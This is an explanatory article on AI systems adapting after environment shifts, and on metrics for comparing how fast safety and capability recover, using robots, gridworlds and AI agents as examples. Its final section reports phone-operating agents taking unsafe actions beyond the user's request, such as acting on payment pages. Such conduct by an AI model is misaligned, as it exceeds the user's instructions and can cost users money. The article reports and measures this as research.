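# How AI systems behave while adapting to a changed environment, and whether safety recovers more slowly than capability

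## What happens between a change in the environment and recovery?

Most AI systems learn under one set of conditions and then work under others. For example, a robot's joints may wear or its floor may get wet, traffic may get heavier, or an office may move its files and change its rules. Some systems adjust to such changes, but this takes time, and meanwhile their behaviour fits the old conditions better than the new ones. This period has no standard name, so "adaptation window" is used here to mean the time from a change in the environment until the system meets a stated criterion for recovery. During the window, the system may do its task badly, which is a loss of capability, or it may breach a safety constraint, which is a limit on what it may do or cause.

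A warehouse robot that learned to drive on dry concrete might suddenly meet a patch of soapy water. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of that change. The researchers drove a 40 kg wheeled robot back and forth at full speed on five indoor floors. The coefficient of friction was 0.39 on bare concrete and 0.15 on concrete covered with a film of body wash and baby oil. When the wheels reversed, the robot's body followed 0.215 seconds later on the bare concrete and 0.494 seconds later on the soapy concrete.

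A vehicle's shortest braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, that is about 0.3 metres on the dry concrete and nearly 0.8 on the soap. A robot that learned to start braking half a metre from a person therefore stops in time on the concrete but hits the person at almost 0.9 metres per second on the soap, though its deliveries may still be on schedule.

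After this drop, a system can adapt. *RMA* (short for "rapid motor adaptation"; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) documents one such case in detail. A four-legged robot with its feet wrapped in plastic walked across a plastic sheet covered in oil. About two seconds into the run, its feet began to slip and its regular gait broke up. A small onboard neural network, which estimates the conditions from the last half-second of sensor data and actions, revised its estimate, and the robot walked on. It got across in 90% of runs. Afterwards the rhythm of the gait was roughly what it had been, but the torque at the knee had settled slightly higher, and the network's estimate stayed at its new value because the floor was still slippery. The robot had recovered into a new steady state, so a criterion that required every quantity to return to its old value would have counted it as never recovered.

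### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, supplies the usual vocabulary. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. The reward is a number that measures progress on the task, such as metres covered or parcels delivered. Designers who care about safety add another number, the cost, which counts or sums violations. In a test that Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built for *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, a simulated running robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeds 3.2096 metres per second, and 0 otherwise. The budget, d, is the most cost the designers allow. The policy then has to

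maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s at step t, E is the average over everything that chance might bring, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The name for this is a constrained Markov decision process. Several limits mean several inequalities.

Coursey and colleagues model a changing environment by letting the dynamics, reward, cost and budget depend on the current conditions. They require the policy to stay within budget under those conditions and under all the conditions it has already trained on. Their example is a Mars rover, which meets terrain that no simulator contained and may return to ground it has crossed before. Its parts degrade, and tipping over once can end the mission.

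The inequality gives less protection than it seems to, because it limits only an average. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with hard constraints, which must hold at every step. Constraints on the probability of a violation and on the size of the worst outcomes fall between the two. Coursey and colleagues call transient violations during adaptation unacceptable in physical systems, yet they model safety as a soft constraint, which need hold only on average, so that they can study the trade-off between safety and adaptation. Their formal problem therefore permits transient violations.

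### What can change

"The environment changed" can mean several different things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into the parts that generate it:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The system is in state s, receives observation o, takes action a, moves to state s′ and gets reward r. A separate mechanism generates each of these five, and a shift is a change in at least one mechanism. To test the five separately, Wibowo and colleagues trained agents in a Gridworld, a simulated board of 30 by 30 cells with obstacles and a target. After 250 episodes, they changed one mechanism while the agents kept learning.

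| What shifts | In a warehouse | In the Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot begins its day at another dock | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Observations | Spray fogs the camera | The agent's view slides by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper chip runs the same network at lower precision | The scores that decide the action become coarser |
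| Dynamics | Water lowers the friction | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Reward | Managers put more weight on speed | Moves cost more, while obstacles and the target count for less |

The wet floor belongs under dynamics, since the same braking command now leads to a different next state. In the reward row, the penalty before the change was 0.0001 for a move and 10 for hitting an obstacle, so one collision weighed as much as 100,000 moves. Afterward the penalties were 0.1 and 1, so a collision weighed as much as ten moves, though the obstacles themselves had not changed. When only the reward discourages collisions, changing it also changes the safety standard, which is a good reason to keep cost as a separate number.

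In this scheme, a shift happens when a mechanism in the environment changes. New data alone and updates to a policy's own weights do not count. For example, obstacles that always move by one fixed rule produce new observations at every step without a shift, but a switch to random movement would be one. The adaptation window therefore starts when the mechanism changes, which may be well before anyone sees performance drop.

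Wibowo and colleagues also separate the immediate impact of a shift, which they measure before the system has learned anything from the new conditions, from the system's performance while it learns. A collision in the first second on the soap is part of the immediate impact, and faster learning could not have prevented it.

How well an agent recovers depends on its learning algorithm as well as on the shift. In a comparison of two standard algorithms, DQN came back close to its earlier success rate after the obstacles began to move, but PPO's recovery was limited, and this shift harmed it more than the other four did. With only five runs per condition, the exact ranking may not hold up. Still, it seems unwise to give a recovery time for an algorithm without specifying the type of shift, or the reverse. These curves also measure only success at reaching the target, not safety separately.

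### Four ways to adapt

The most general way to adapt is to keep training, so that new experience updates the network's weights. Coursey and colleagues do this with simulated robots that lose a limb, or get it back, every million time steps. In principle, further training can cope with changes that nobody foresaw. But the system has to collect experience of the new conditions with a policy that does not yet suit them, and it may violate safety constraints while doing so.

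A system can also adapt without changing its weights, by inferring the new conditions from recent inputs, as the walking robot on the oil does. Kumar and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation, using the true friction, load, motor strength and terrain height. These came to 17 numbers, which an encoder compressed to eight. They then trained a second network to estimate those eight numbers from half a second of the robot's own history. On the real robot, the estimate updates ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second, so several actions rely on an old estimate even when all goes well. In simulated tests where conditions changed at random mid-run, the robot succeeded 52.1% of the time without the estimator, 73.5% with it and 76.2% when given the true values. The estimator closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between having no information about the conditions and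 having the true values. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier method that needed four to eight minutes of trials on the real robot to tune itself.

A policy with internal memory can make this kind of inference without a separate estimator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) tested this ability by interrupting a run after the 10th and 30th cube rotations to wipe the policy's memory, change the physics or disable a random joint. It recorded the time each rotation took and the probability of failure, averaged over 10,000 trials. Few experiments track two quantities through the same disturbance, though both of these measure task performance.

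An older method, from control engineering, is to adjust a controller's gains, the multipliers that turn measurements such as a joint's speed into motor commands. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, trained a simulated two-legged runner, froze its policy and, 200,000 steps into its use, halved the friction in all six joints, as fresh lubrication might. Performance fell sharply and stayed down. They then put an adjustable controller between the policy and the joints. Under this controller, a joint's damping is roughly 2ζω − k, where ζ is friction, ω is the joint's natural frequency and k is the gain on joint speed. If k is zero, halving the original friction ζ reduces the damping from 2ζω to ζω, and setting k to −ζω restores it. Without measuring ζ, the controller compares the joint's motion with a model fitted to the 200,000 steps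 before the change and adjusts k to reduce the difference. This got the runner running again without changing the policy. The method suits this problem unusually well because only the joints had changed, not the right gait. Vernade and colleagues also had to modify the standard update in a way that gives up its theoretical guarantees.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often adapt by revising stored notes about where things are and which rules apply, while their weights stay fixed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models in 18 simulated workplaces and made 26 changes without telling the agents. The best model averaged 81 out of 100 over all tasks, but 50 on the first task that a change affected.

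An agent can appear to have adapted before it has fully done so. If a delivery folder moves, the agent may search for it, find it and complete the task, but leave the old location in its notes. Huang and colleagues found that when the notes had been right before the change, they contained the correct replacement 21% of the time after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. An outdated folder location leads to a few extra searches. An outdated note about who may authorise a payment could do more harm, and completing the task would not reveal the error.

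A system can combine these methods. A frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change in use, can still adapt if it infers conditions from its inputs or has an adaptive controller beneath it. After a drop, a system with none of the four methods stays at the lower level until the old conditions return or somebody steps in.

### A safe start and a safe end

Suppose the warehouse robot commits one violation per 10,000 decisions on the dry floor, and does equally well on the wet floor after retraining. Retraining takes 2,000 decisions, and one in 50 of those is a violation. Over 100,000 decisions, including retraining, the robot commits about 50 violations, 40 of them during the 2% of decisions it made while retraining. It would stay within a budget of 100 violations, and an inspector who visited before the spill and again a week later would also pass it.

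Ordinary training does not rule out a period of unsafe behaviour between a change in the environment and recovery. Vernade and colleagues point out that learning algorithms are designed to reach a good final policy, and that following the gradient of the objective does not ensure good behaviour during learning. Constraints written into the costs can also be broken during that time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a policy may become unsafe before its long-run performance has visibly declined, and that slow recovery of safe behaviour then appears as bursts of violations. He offers this more as a premise than as a finding, but the braking example shows how it can happen.

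*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints* warns that the constraint itself can also go out of date. The rule "brake half a metre before a person" was sound on dry concrete, but on the soap the robot can obey it and still hit someone.

Reward is a poor guide to safety during adaptation. In simulations with strongly changing conditions, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) found that learning without constraints produced high reward but substantially more violations, while fixed constraints reduced violations but remained vulnerable to the changes. Safety can also outlast capability. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the estimator and loaded their robot with more than 8 kg, it rarely fell but did not move forward.

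Either safety or capability can recover before the other, so their recovery times must be measured separately. Recovery time is the time from the shift until a measured quantity returns to a stated level. The safety lag is the recovery time of safety minus that of capability in the same run, so it is positive when the system regains its capability before it returns to its safety limits. According to Tomashevskiy, research on changing environments has mostly followed the recovery of performance and paid less attention to safety during the transition. That leaves open whether safety and capability recover at the same speed and, if not, which tends to recover later.

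## How is recovery time measured?

Suppose the warehouse robot made 100 deliveries an hour before the spill and 40 just after it. It then improves quickly at first, and more slowly as it nears its old rate. A simple curve with this shape is

deliveries per hour = 100 − 60·e^(−t/10)

where t is the number of hours since the spill. To get a recovery time from the curve, somebody has to decide which level counts as recovered. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, define the moment of recovery as

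T_δ = the first t ≥ τ at which J̄ₜ ≥ J* − δ

where τ is the time of the shift, J* the performance before it, J̄ₜ the smoothed performance at time t, and δ the shortfall that the experimenter tolerates. The recovery time is then T_δ − τ. Smoothing usually means averaging over recent steps or episodes, so that one lucky run does not count as a recovery.

The measured recovery time depends heavily on the tolerance. On the curve above, the robot comes within δ deliveries of its old rate after 10·ln(60/δ) hours, which is 18 hours for a tolerance of 10 deliveries, 25 hours for 5 and 41 hours for 1. *Tracking Drift* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in changing environments, allows no tolerance, so performance has to return to its level before the change. It never would on a smooth curve like this one; it may in noisy data, but when it does so depends partly on chance. To compare tasks of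 different lengths, *Tracking Drift* adds up the recovery times after all the changes in a run and divides by the total number of training steps. If the recoveries do not overlap, the result is the share of training that the system spent recovering.

Taken literally, the definition of T_δ gives a recovery time of zero, because just after the shift the smoothed value still consists almost entirely of earlier results and so lies within δ of the old level. The search for recovery therefore has to begin after performance has dropped. Wibowo and colleagues start it at the lowest point after the shift.

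### Depth, speed and final level

Jayasinghe and colleagues mostly report a more lenient measure, TTR-50, which is the number of steps until smoothed reward regains half of what it lost. The warehouse robot reaches this threshold, 70 deliveries an hour, after 6.9 hours. The measure is useful for systems that never recover fully, but the threshold depends on the size of the drop. A second robot that fell only to 80 deliveries an hour would have to reach 90. If it recovered at the same relative pace, it would also take 6.9 hours, but it would lose about 200 deliveries in total, compared with about 600 for the first robot.

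Recovery area under the curve shows this difference. It is the average performance after the shift divided by the level before it. Over the first 50 hours, it is 0.88 for the robot that fell to 40 deliveries and 0.96 for the one that fell to 80. The steady-state ratio, which is the level where performance settles divided by the old level, is close to 1 for both robots.

These measures can rank systems in opposite orders. When Jayasinghe and colleagues weakened the motors of a simulated four-legged robot, two classical adaptive controllers regained half of what they had lost sooner than the researchers' own method did, but collected less reward over the whole recovery. That can happen because a deeper drop lowers the halfway mark, and because reaching the mark only briefly still counts.

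*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proposed another set of measures for agents that learn in small grid worlds whose rules change partway through training. In the demonstration, an agent trained for 500,000 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Then that key stopped working, and a different key opened the door.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Reward after the change without any adaptation, minus the reward of an agent that acts at random | 0.0531 |
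| One-shot adaptive performance | Reward after one episode under the new rules | 0.22 |
| Adaptive efficiency | Steps under the new rules until performance converges | About 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Reward after convergence, minus that of the random agent | 0.8 |

The random agent earned nothing in this task, so the reward figures are also the agent's actual rewards. Its final reward of 0.8 was lower than its reward with the old key. By adaptive efficiency, the agent had adapted after 300,000 steps because its learning curve had flattened out, but it had not recovered if recovery requires a return to the old reward level.

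The names of these measures can mislead as much as the numbers, because the same name can have different definitions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) redefines resilience as the best performance before the change minus the unadapted performance after it. Under this definition, the agent with the wrong key would have a resilience of about 0.75 or more instead of 0.05, and a high value would be bad rather than good. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls much the same difference "novelty impact", which is a clearer name.

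### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine depth, speed and final level into a single number, the shift adaptation score (SAS). They first rescale performance to a quantity Z that runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). From the curve of Z they take:

- Z_pre and Z_post, the averages over a window before the shift and a window of length H_post after it
- Z_min and Z_end, the lowest and the last value in the window after the shift
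- Δ_rec = Z_end − Z_min, the rebound from the lowest point
- T_rec, the time from the shift until Z reaches a fixed target at or after its lowest point

T_rec is 0 if performance never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the target. If the system needs to recover but misses the target, T_rec equals H_post, the whole window. An adjusted average then gives some weight to performance before the shift:

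Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (1 + (1 − Z_post))] · (Z_post − Z_pre)

The adjustment moves Z_post toward Z_pre, by at most half the distance between them. The score itself is

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

and it lies between 0 and 1.

Recovery time has little effect on the score. For a system with Z_final = 0.80, Z_end = 0.85 and Δ_rec = 0.5, the numerator is about 0.825. If recovery takes a tenth of the window, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 1.0075 and the score is 0.82. If it takes six-tenths, the denominator is 1.045 and the score is 0.79. Making recovery six times as long therefore lowers the score by only 0.03. In practice, a slow recovery would usually also lower Z_post, and therefore Z_final, but a deep, short drop can lower Z_post just as much.

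With Z_final and Z_end held fixed, a deeper low point also raises the score, because it makes the rebound larger and a larger rebound reduces the penalty for slowness. In the slower case above, moving the low point from 0.35 to 0.05 raises the score from 0.79 to 0.81. For a quantity like safety, a deeper low point should lower the score, since a short collapse can do most of the harm.

Wibowo and colleagues applied the score to their Gridworld test, with a window of 150 episodes after the shift and a success rate of 0.90 as the recovery target. Besides DQN and PPO, they tested a third standard algorithm, A2C. These are the average scores over five runs:

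| What shifts | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN scores best of the three algorithms when the dynamics or the reward change, A2C when the starting state changes, and PPO when the observations or the policy implementation change. DQN got its best score under changed dynamics, while A2C and PPO got their worst. Averaged over the five shifts, the algorithms look nearly interchangeable, with scores of 0.65, 0.62 and 0.60. Several gaps in the table, including those in the policy-implementation row, are small compared with the variation between runs, but the gap of about 0.4 under changed dynamics is hard to explain by that variation.

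The recovery times behind these scores are less informative. Before any shift, A2C succeeded in about 81% of episodes and PPO in about 73%, so to "recover" to 90% they had to exceed their original averages. PPO's mean recovery time was similar after the observation shift (87 episodes) and the dynamics shift (84), although its final success rate was 90% after the first and 40% after the second. These means combine actual recovery times with zeros for runs that needed no recovery and 150s for runs that never recovered. Several means are exactly 30, 60 or 90 episodes, which would result if one, two or three of five runs failed and the rest counted as zero. Probably no run in those conditions recovered at the reported time.

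Smoothing also hides the start of the window. The success rate in this test is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. When DQN's starting position moved, its measured immediate impact was −0.02, which is the largest drop the measure permits, though it looks negligible. A mean of −0.02 over five runs implies that all five failed their first episode under the new conditions. Averaging also delays the end of the window. After 50 straight failures, an agent that suddenly succeeded every time would need 45 episodes, almost a third of the time available, to bring the average back to 0.90.

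### First touch or lasting return

T_δ is the first time performance reaches the threshold, even if it falls again immediately, so noise can make a system appear to have recovered when it has not. If a system that has not recovered has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at any one measurement, and the measurements are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 measurements is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Measuring more often therefore shortens the apparent recovery time even though the system itself has not changed.

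Under a stricter rule, the system has recovered only if its performance stays above the threshold for a further h steps. The right h depends on how much performance fluctuates in ordinary conditions, because the rule is too strict if the system would often fail it without any shift. A good way to choose h is to test the rule on runs in which nothing changes.

Continuing to measure after the first good reading also catches delayed damage. In the Gridworld, making DQN's action scores coarser had little immediate effect, but performance declined later. A2C improved briefly after the obstacles began to move, then got worse.

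### Back to what level?

A return to the old level is a natural goal only if that level is still the best the system can reach. Balloch and colleagues classify changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. If a door that needed one key now needs two, the best solution gets longer, and they call the change a barrier. If the door no longer needs a key, the best solution gets shorter, and the change is a shortcut. If the door needs a different key, the length stays the same, and the change is a delta.

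After a barrier is added, even a perfectly adapted agent may earn less than before, which makes its recovery time to the old level infinite. After a shortcut is added, an agent can keep its old behavior and have a recovery time of zero without ever discovering the shortcut. Balloch avoids both problems by counting the steps until an agent reaches 95% of the maximum on the new task. This works well in a small grid world, but nobody knows the maximum for a robot in a warehouse. The practical substitute is the best result that any tested method achieved, so one method's recovery time can change when somebody adds another to the comparison.

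For a system that is still learning, a third reference is the level it would have reached without the shift. PPO's success rate in the Gridworld rose from 73% before the policy-implementation shift to 81% after it, but the agents that experienced no shift improved even more. The shift therefore reduced PPO's improvement, which a comparison with its old average would not show.

Whether a system counts as recovered can even depend on how its returns are rescaled. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a return of −100 on a task whose returns range from −1000 to 0. Rescaled from 0 to 1, this return is 0.90, exactly their recovery target. If the experimenter had chosen −200 as the lower bound, the same return would be 0.50, well below the target.

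Measured recovery time can be misleading when a change does no harm. In Goel and colleagues' crafting game, agents gather materials to make a pogo stick, and in one test a chest containing all the ingredients appears. The learning agents' success rate stayed at or near 100%, yet their time to adapt was recorded as 24,000 steps in every run. The researchers explain that performance never fell far enough to require adaptation, so these agents trained for a fixed number of episodes. The 24,000 steps are the length of that training. Under Wibowo and colleagues' rule, an agent that stayed above the recovery target would have a recovery time of zero.

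### Runs that never recover

Some systems will not have recovered by the time an experiment ends. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulate 5,000 steps and introduce the shift at step 500, so if a run has not regained half the drop by the end, they can only report a recovery time of "at least 4,500" steps. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The system might have recovered later, or it might never have recovered.

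Leaving out runs that never converge can make an unreliable method look fast. Balloch compared plain PPO with versions that explore in different ways, in a maze where lava that had been safe to cross became deadly. RE3, which rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of states, adapted fastest on average, in 0.896 million steps. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, took 0.963 million. But these averages cover only the runs that converged on the new task, which were 20% of the RE3 runs and 80% of the NoisyNets runs. For most purposes, NoisyNets is the better choice here.

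Balloch's other main measure, transfer area under the curve, leads to the same conclusion. It is the mean of the final reward on the old task and the average reward while learning the new one. NoisyNets scores 0.84 and RE3 scores 0.68. The measure includes runs that never converged on the new task, because an area can be calculated without a recovery time. However, a short, deep drop and a long, shallow one can produce the same area.

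The same selection occurs whenever researchers time only successful attempts. For instance, *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) defines time-to-success for robot policies as a median over successful attempts. This is a reasonable way to describe those attempts if the success rate is reported alongside it.

The Gridworld test records the time limit as the recovery time for runs that never recover. This includes the failures in the average but makes the average depend on the length of the experiment. If three of five runs never recover and the other two need no recovery and count as zero, the mean is 90 episodes with a 150-episode window and 180 with a 300-episode window. A median over all runs is often better. If eight of ten runs recover, the median is an observed time, but if only two do, it can only be reported as longer than the experiment.

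Medical researchers face the same difficulty with patients who leave a study early, and their standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier curve, carries over directly. It estimates the share of runs that have not yet recovered by time t:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all recovery times tᵢ ≤ t

where dᵢ is the number of runs that recover at time tᵢ and nᵢ the number still unrecovered and under observation just before. Suppose that two of ten robots recover at hour 5, the battery of another dies at hour 6, and one more recovers at hour 8. The share still unrecovered is then 0.8 × 6/7, or about 69%. The robot with the dead battery counts until hour 6 and then drops out of the calculation.

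This method assumes that the runs that drop out would have recovered at the same rate as the rest. That may be true when a battery runs flat, but not when a robot breaks in a fall. Treating the broken robot's run as cut short would remove the worst safety failures from the recovery estimate, so a crash should count as a failure to recover.

### Measuring safety from the moment of change

Recovery time for safety has to be measured with violation rates over a period of time, because a single step shows only whether a violation occurred. Even a dangerous robot usually "returns to zero violations" one step after a collision. Tomashevskiy defines three such rates and a curve. Let vₜ be 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 otherwise, and let τ₁ to τ_K be the times at which conditions change.

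- The early violation rate is the average of vₜ over the first H steps after a change, averaged over all K changes. Tomashevskiy uses H = 1,000.
- The tail violation rate is the same average over a later stretch, from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after each change.
- The peak rolling rate is the highest average of vₜ over any W consecutive steps in the run, with W = 1,000.
- The violation probability by time since the change is Pr(vₜ = 1 | Δₜ), where Δₜ is the number of steps since the latest change.

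The retraining warehouse robot commits one violation in every 50 decisions for the first 2,000 decisions, and one in every 10,000 afterwards. With an early window of 1,000 decisions, its early violation rate is 2% and its tail rate is 0.01%, a clear sign of a dangerous period that ended. With an early window of 10,000 decisions, the early rate would be only 0.4%, because most of the window would fall after the retraining.

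The peak rate depends on its window in the same way. If 50 violations occur within 100 steps and no others occur nearby, the peak is 50% when W is 100 and 5% when W is 1,000. Because the peak rate measures the worst stretch of a run regardless of cause, the peak may occur far from any change. Longer runs also have more opportunities to produce a high peak.

Only the curve of violation probability directly gives a recovery time for safety, which is the delay after which the probability stays below an allowed level. But estimating the curve takes a lot of data. If violations occur once in 10,000 steps, an experimenter needs about 10,000 observations at a given delay to expect one violation. Grouping neighbouring delays reduces the number of observations needed at each delay, but makes the measured recovery time less precise.

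Tomashevskiy reports violations without a full analysis of task performance, and the Gridworld test measures task performance without a full analysis of safety. Neither experiment can therefore show whether safety recovers more slowly than capability.

### A second shift inside the window

All of these definitions work best when the system has time to settle before conditions change again. Wibowo and colleagues require that the windows before and after a shift contain no other shift.

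Tomashevskiy's main experiment is far from meeting that condition. A simulated car merges into motorway traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness switch between regimes. At every step the current regime continues with a probability of 0.5, so it lasts two steps on average, and the 1,000-step early window after one switch contains about 500 more switches. The ordinary learning agent had a violation rate of 6.90% in the early window and 6.98% in the tail window. The simplest explanation for the similarity is that both windows sample the same mixture of regimes, rather than that the switches did no special harm or that the agent never recovered from them. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the rates describe behaviour around switches, not recovery from an isolated one.

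Even in the slowest setting he tried, where a regime continues with a probability of 0.99 at each step and lasts 100 steps on average, about ten further switches still fall in the early window. The probability would have to be 0.9998 for regimes to last 5,000 steps on average, the full span of his measures. The curve by time since the latest switch avoids this overlap, but with a probability of 0.5 it has almost no data at long delays, since only about 20 steps in a run of 20,000 come ten or more steps after a switch.

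A second shift can also distort the reference level. Suppose the warehouse robot made 100 deliveries an hour, fell to 40 after the first shift, and had climbed back to 70 when its wheels began to wear and its rate fell to 50. If the experimenter uses the level just before the second shift as the reference, the robot counts as recovered once it returns to 70. If this happens repeatedly, performance can keep declining even though each recovery looks quick. Using the last settled level as the reference prevents this, but the two recoveries then overlap, and a sum like the one in *Tracking Drift* counts some steps twice. When changes regularly arrive faster than the system recovers, recoveries can't be timed separately, and average performance and the overall violation rate are more useful measures.

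## How can safety recovery and capability recovery be compared fairly?

The safety lag, which is the recovery time of safety minus that of capability, can be positive even when both recover at exactly the same speed. Suppose that, t episodes after a shift, a system has

success rate = 0.90 − 0.40·e^(−t/100)

violation rate = 0.01 + 0.09·e^(−t/100)

The shift cuts success from 90% to 50% and raises violations from 1% to 10%. Both curves have a time constant of 100 episodes, so each closes about 63% of its remaining gap every 100 episodes. Neither lags behind the other, yet the measured recovery times differ widely:

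| Criterion | Episodes after the shift |
|---|---|
| Success regains half of its loss | 69 |
| Violation rate loses half of its increase | 69 |
| Success regains 95% of its old value | 218 |
| Violation rate comes within 2 times its old value | 220 |
| Violation rate comes within 1.5 times its old value | 289 |
| Violation rate comes within 1.1 times its old value | 450 |

If capability counts as recovered at 95% of the old success rate, the safety lag is almost zero under the loosest violation criterion and about 230 episodes under the strictest.

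For a curve of this shape, recovery time is τ·ln(D/ε), where τ is the time constant, D is the initial change and ε is the remaining gap the experimenter tolerates. Success changed by 0.40 with a tolerance of 0.045, a ratio of about 9. Violations changed by 0.09 with a tolerance of 0.001 under the strictest criterion, a ratio of 90. Making the ratio ten times as large adds τ·ln(10), or 230 episodes, to the recovery time.

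Wording both recovery criteria the same way doesn't make the comparison fair. If recovery means returning to within 5% of the old value, success recovers in 218 episodes and the violation rate in 519, a lag of about 300. If the experimenter instead records the share of episodes without a violation, which fell from 99% to 90%, the same criterion gives a safety recovery time of 60 episodes and a lag of about −160, so safety seems to recover first even though the data are identical.

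A large safety lag may reflect a deep initial loss of safety rather than a slow return, so a fair comparison needs to measure the two separately. *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (Metz, Farwig and colleagues, 2026) does this for 16 groups of organisms recovering on former farmland in Ecuador. It fits exponential curves to their recovery and separates resistance, the share of the old-growth value that remained during farming, from the rate of return, because both affect the time needed to reach 90% of the old-growth value.

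The natural way to compare recovery speeds is to measure how long safety and capability each take to regain the same share of their loss. In the example, both curves regain 90% after 230 episodes. But the violation rate is then 1.9%, still nearly twice its old value, which may be too high for a robot that works near people. The permitted violation rate is the better criterion for deciding when to let the robot work near people again, even though the resulting lag is a poor measure of relative speed.

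### Why safety takes longer to confirm

Violations are usually rarer than task failures, so it takes more data to show that they have returned to normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 7.85·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent episodes in each group. Telling 90% success from 80% takes about 200 episodes per group. Telling a 1% violation rate from 2% takes about 2,300, and 0.1% from 0.2% about 23,500.

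Robot experiments are rarely this large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower 95% confidence bound of 83.2% on the success rate. By the same calculation, 20 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 16.8%.

Suppose success and violation rates both return to their old levels at episode 500, and the experimenter already has plenty of data from before the shift. If the experimenter starts a new count at episode 500, they will have enough episodes to compare success rates by about episode 700, but not enough to compare violation rates until about episode 2,800. They will therefore confirm that safety has recovered about 2,100 episodes after confirming that capability has, even though both recovered at the same time.

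Small samples can also produce the opposite error. If the experimenter declares recovery as soon as the violation rate no longer differs significantly from its old value, having less data makes it more likely that recovery is declared too early. A system that still has a 2% violation rate has a 36% chance of getting through 50 episodes without any violation.

Recent work on language models has reduced the number of labelled outputs needed to measure very rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a model trained further to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 outputs typically contained no failures from either the original model or the retrained one, and it took a few hundred thousand outputs to establish that the retraining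 had helped. The paper's method reverses the retraining's effect on the model's output probabilities, then continues in the same direction past the original model until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, it can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The estimates are accurate enough to detect a hundredfold fall in the failure rate, but not to show that the rate is within twice its old value.

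Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ is a failure] · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities of output yᵢ under the original and altered models, respectively. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. However, the estimate applies to one fixed model. An adapting system keeps changing, so the experimenter would have to save copies along the way and estimate each copy's failure rate.

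Near misses can also help estimate the chance of a collision. *Subset simulation* multiplies the probabilities of more common events, such as the chance of coming within a metre of a person and the chance of coming within half a metre once that close. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 this way takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

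Graded scores save data because each trial provides more than a yes or no. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, reports a comparison of policies in which establishing a difference took 80 trials with binary scores and 18 with graded ones. If capability gets a graded score, safety should get one too, such as the smallest distance to a person in each episode. That score needs checking after the shift, because the safe distance may have changed.

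### Inactive agents and busy agents

An agent that does nothing commits few violations. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone-operating agents at about 700 risky moments, such as when a payment page appears after the user has only asked for a song. AutoGLM 9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro took unsafe actions at similar rates, 9.5% and 10.4%, but Gemini took the safe action 62.0% of the time and AutoGLM only 19.0%. In the remaining cases, they did nothing useful. Of the relevant actions each agent took, a third of AutoGLM's were unsafe, compared with a seventh of Gemini's.

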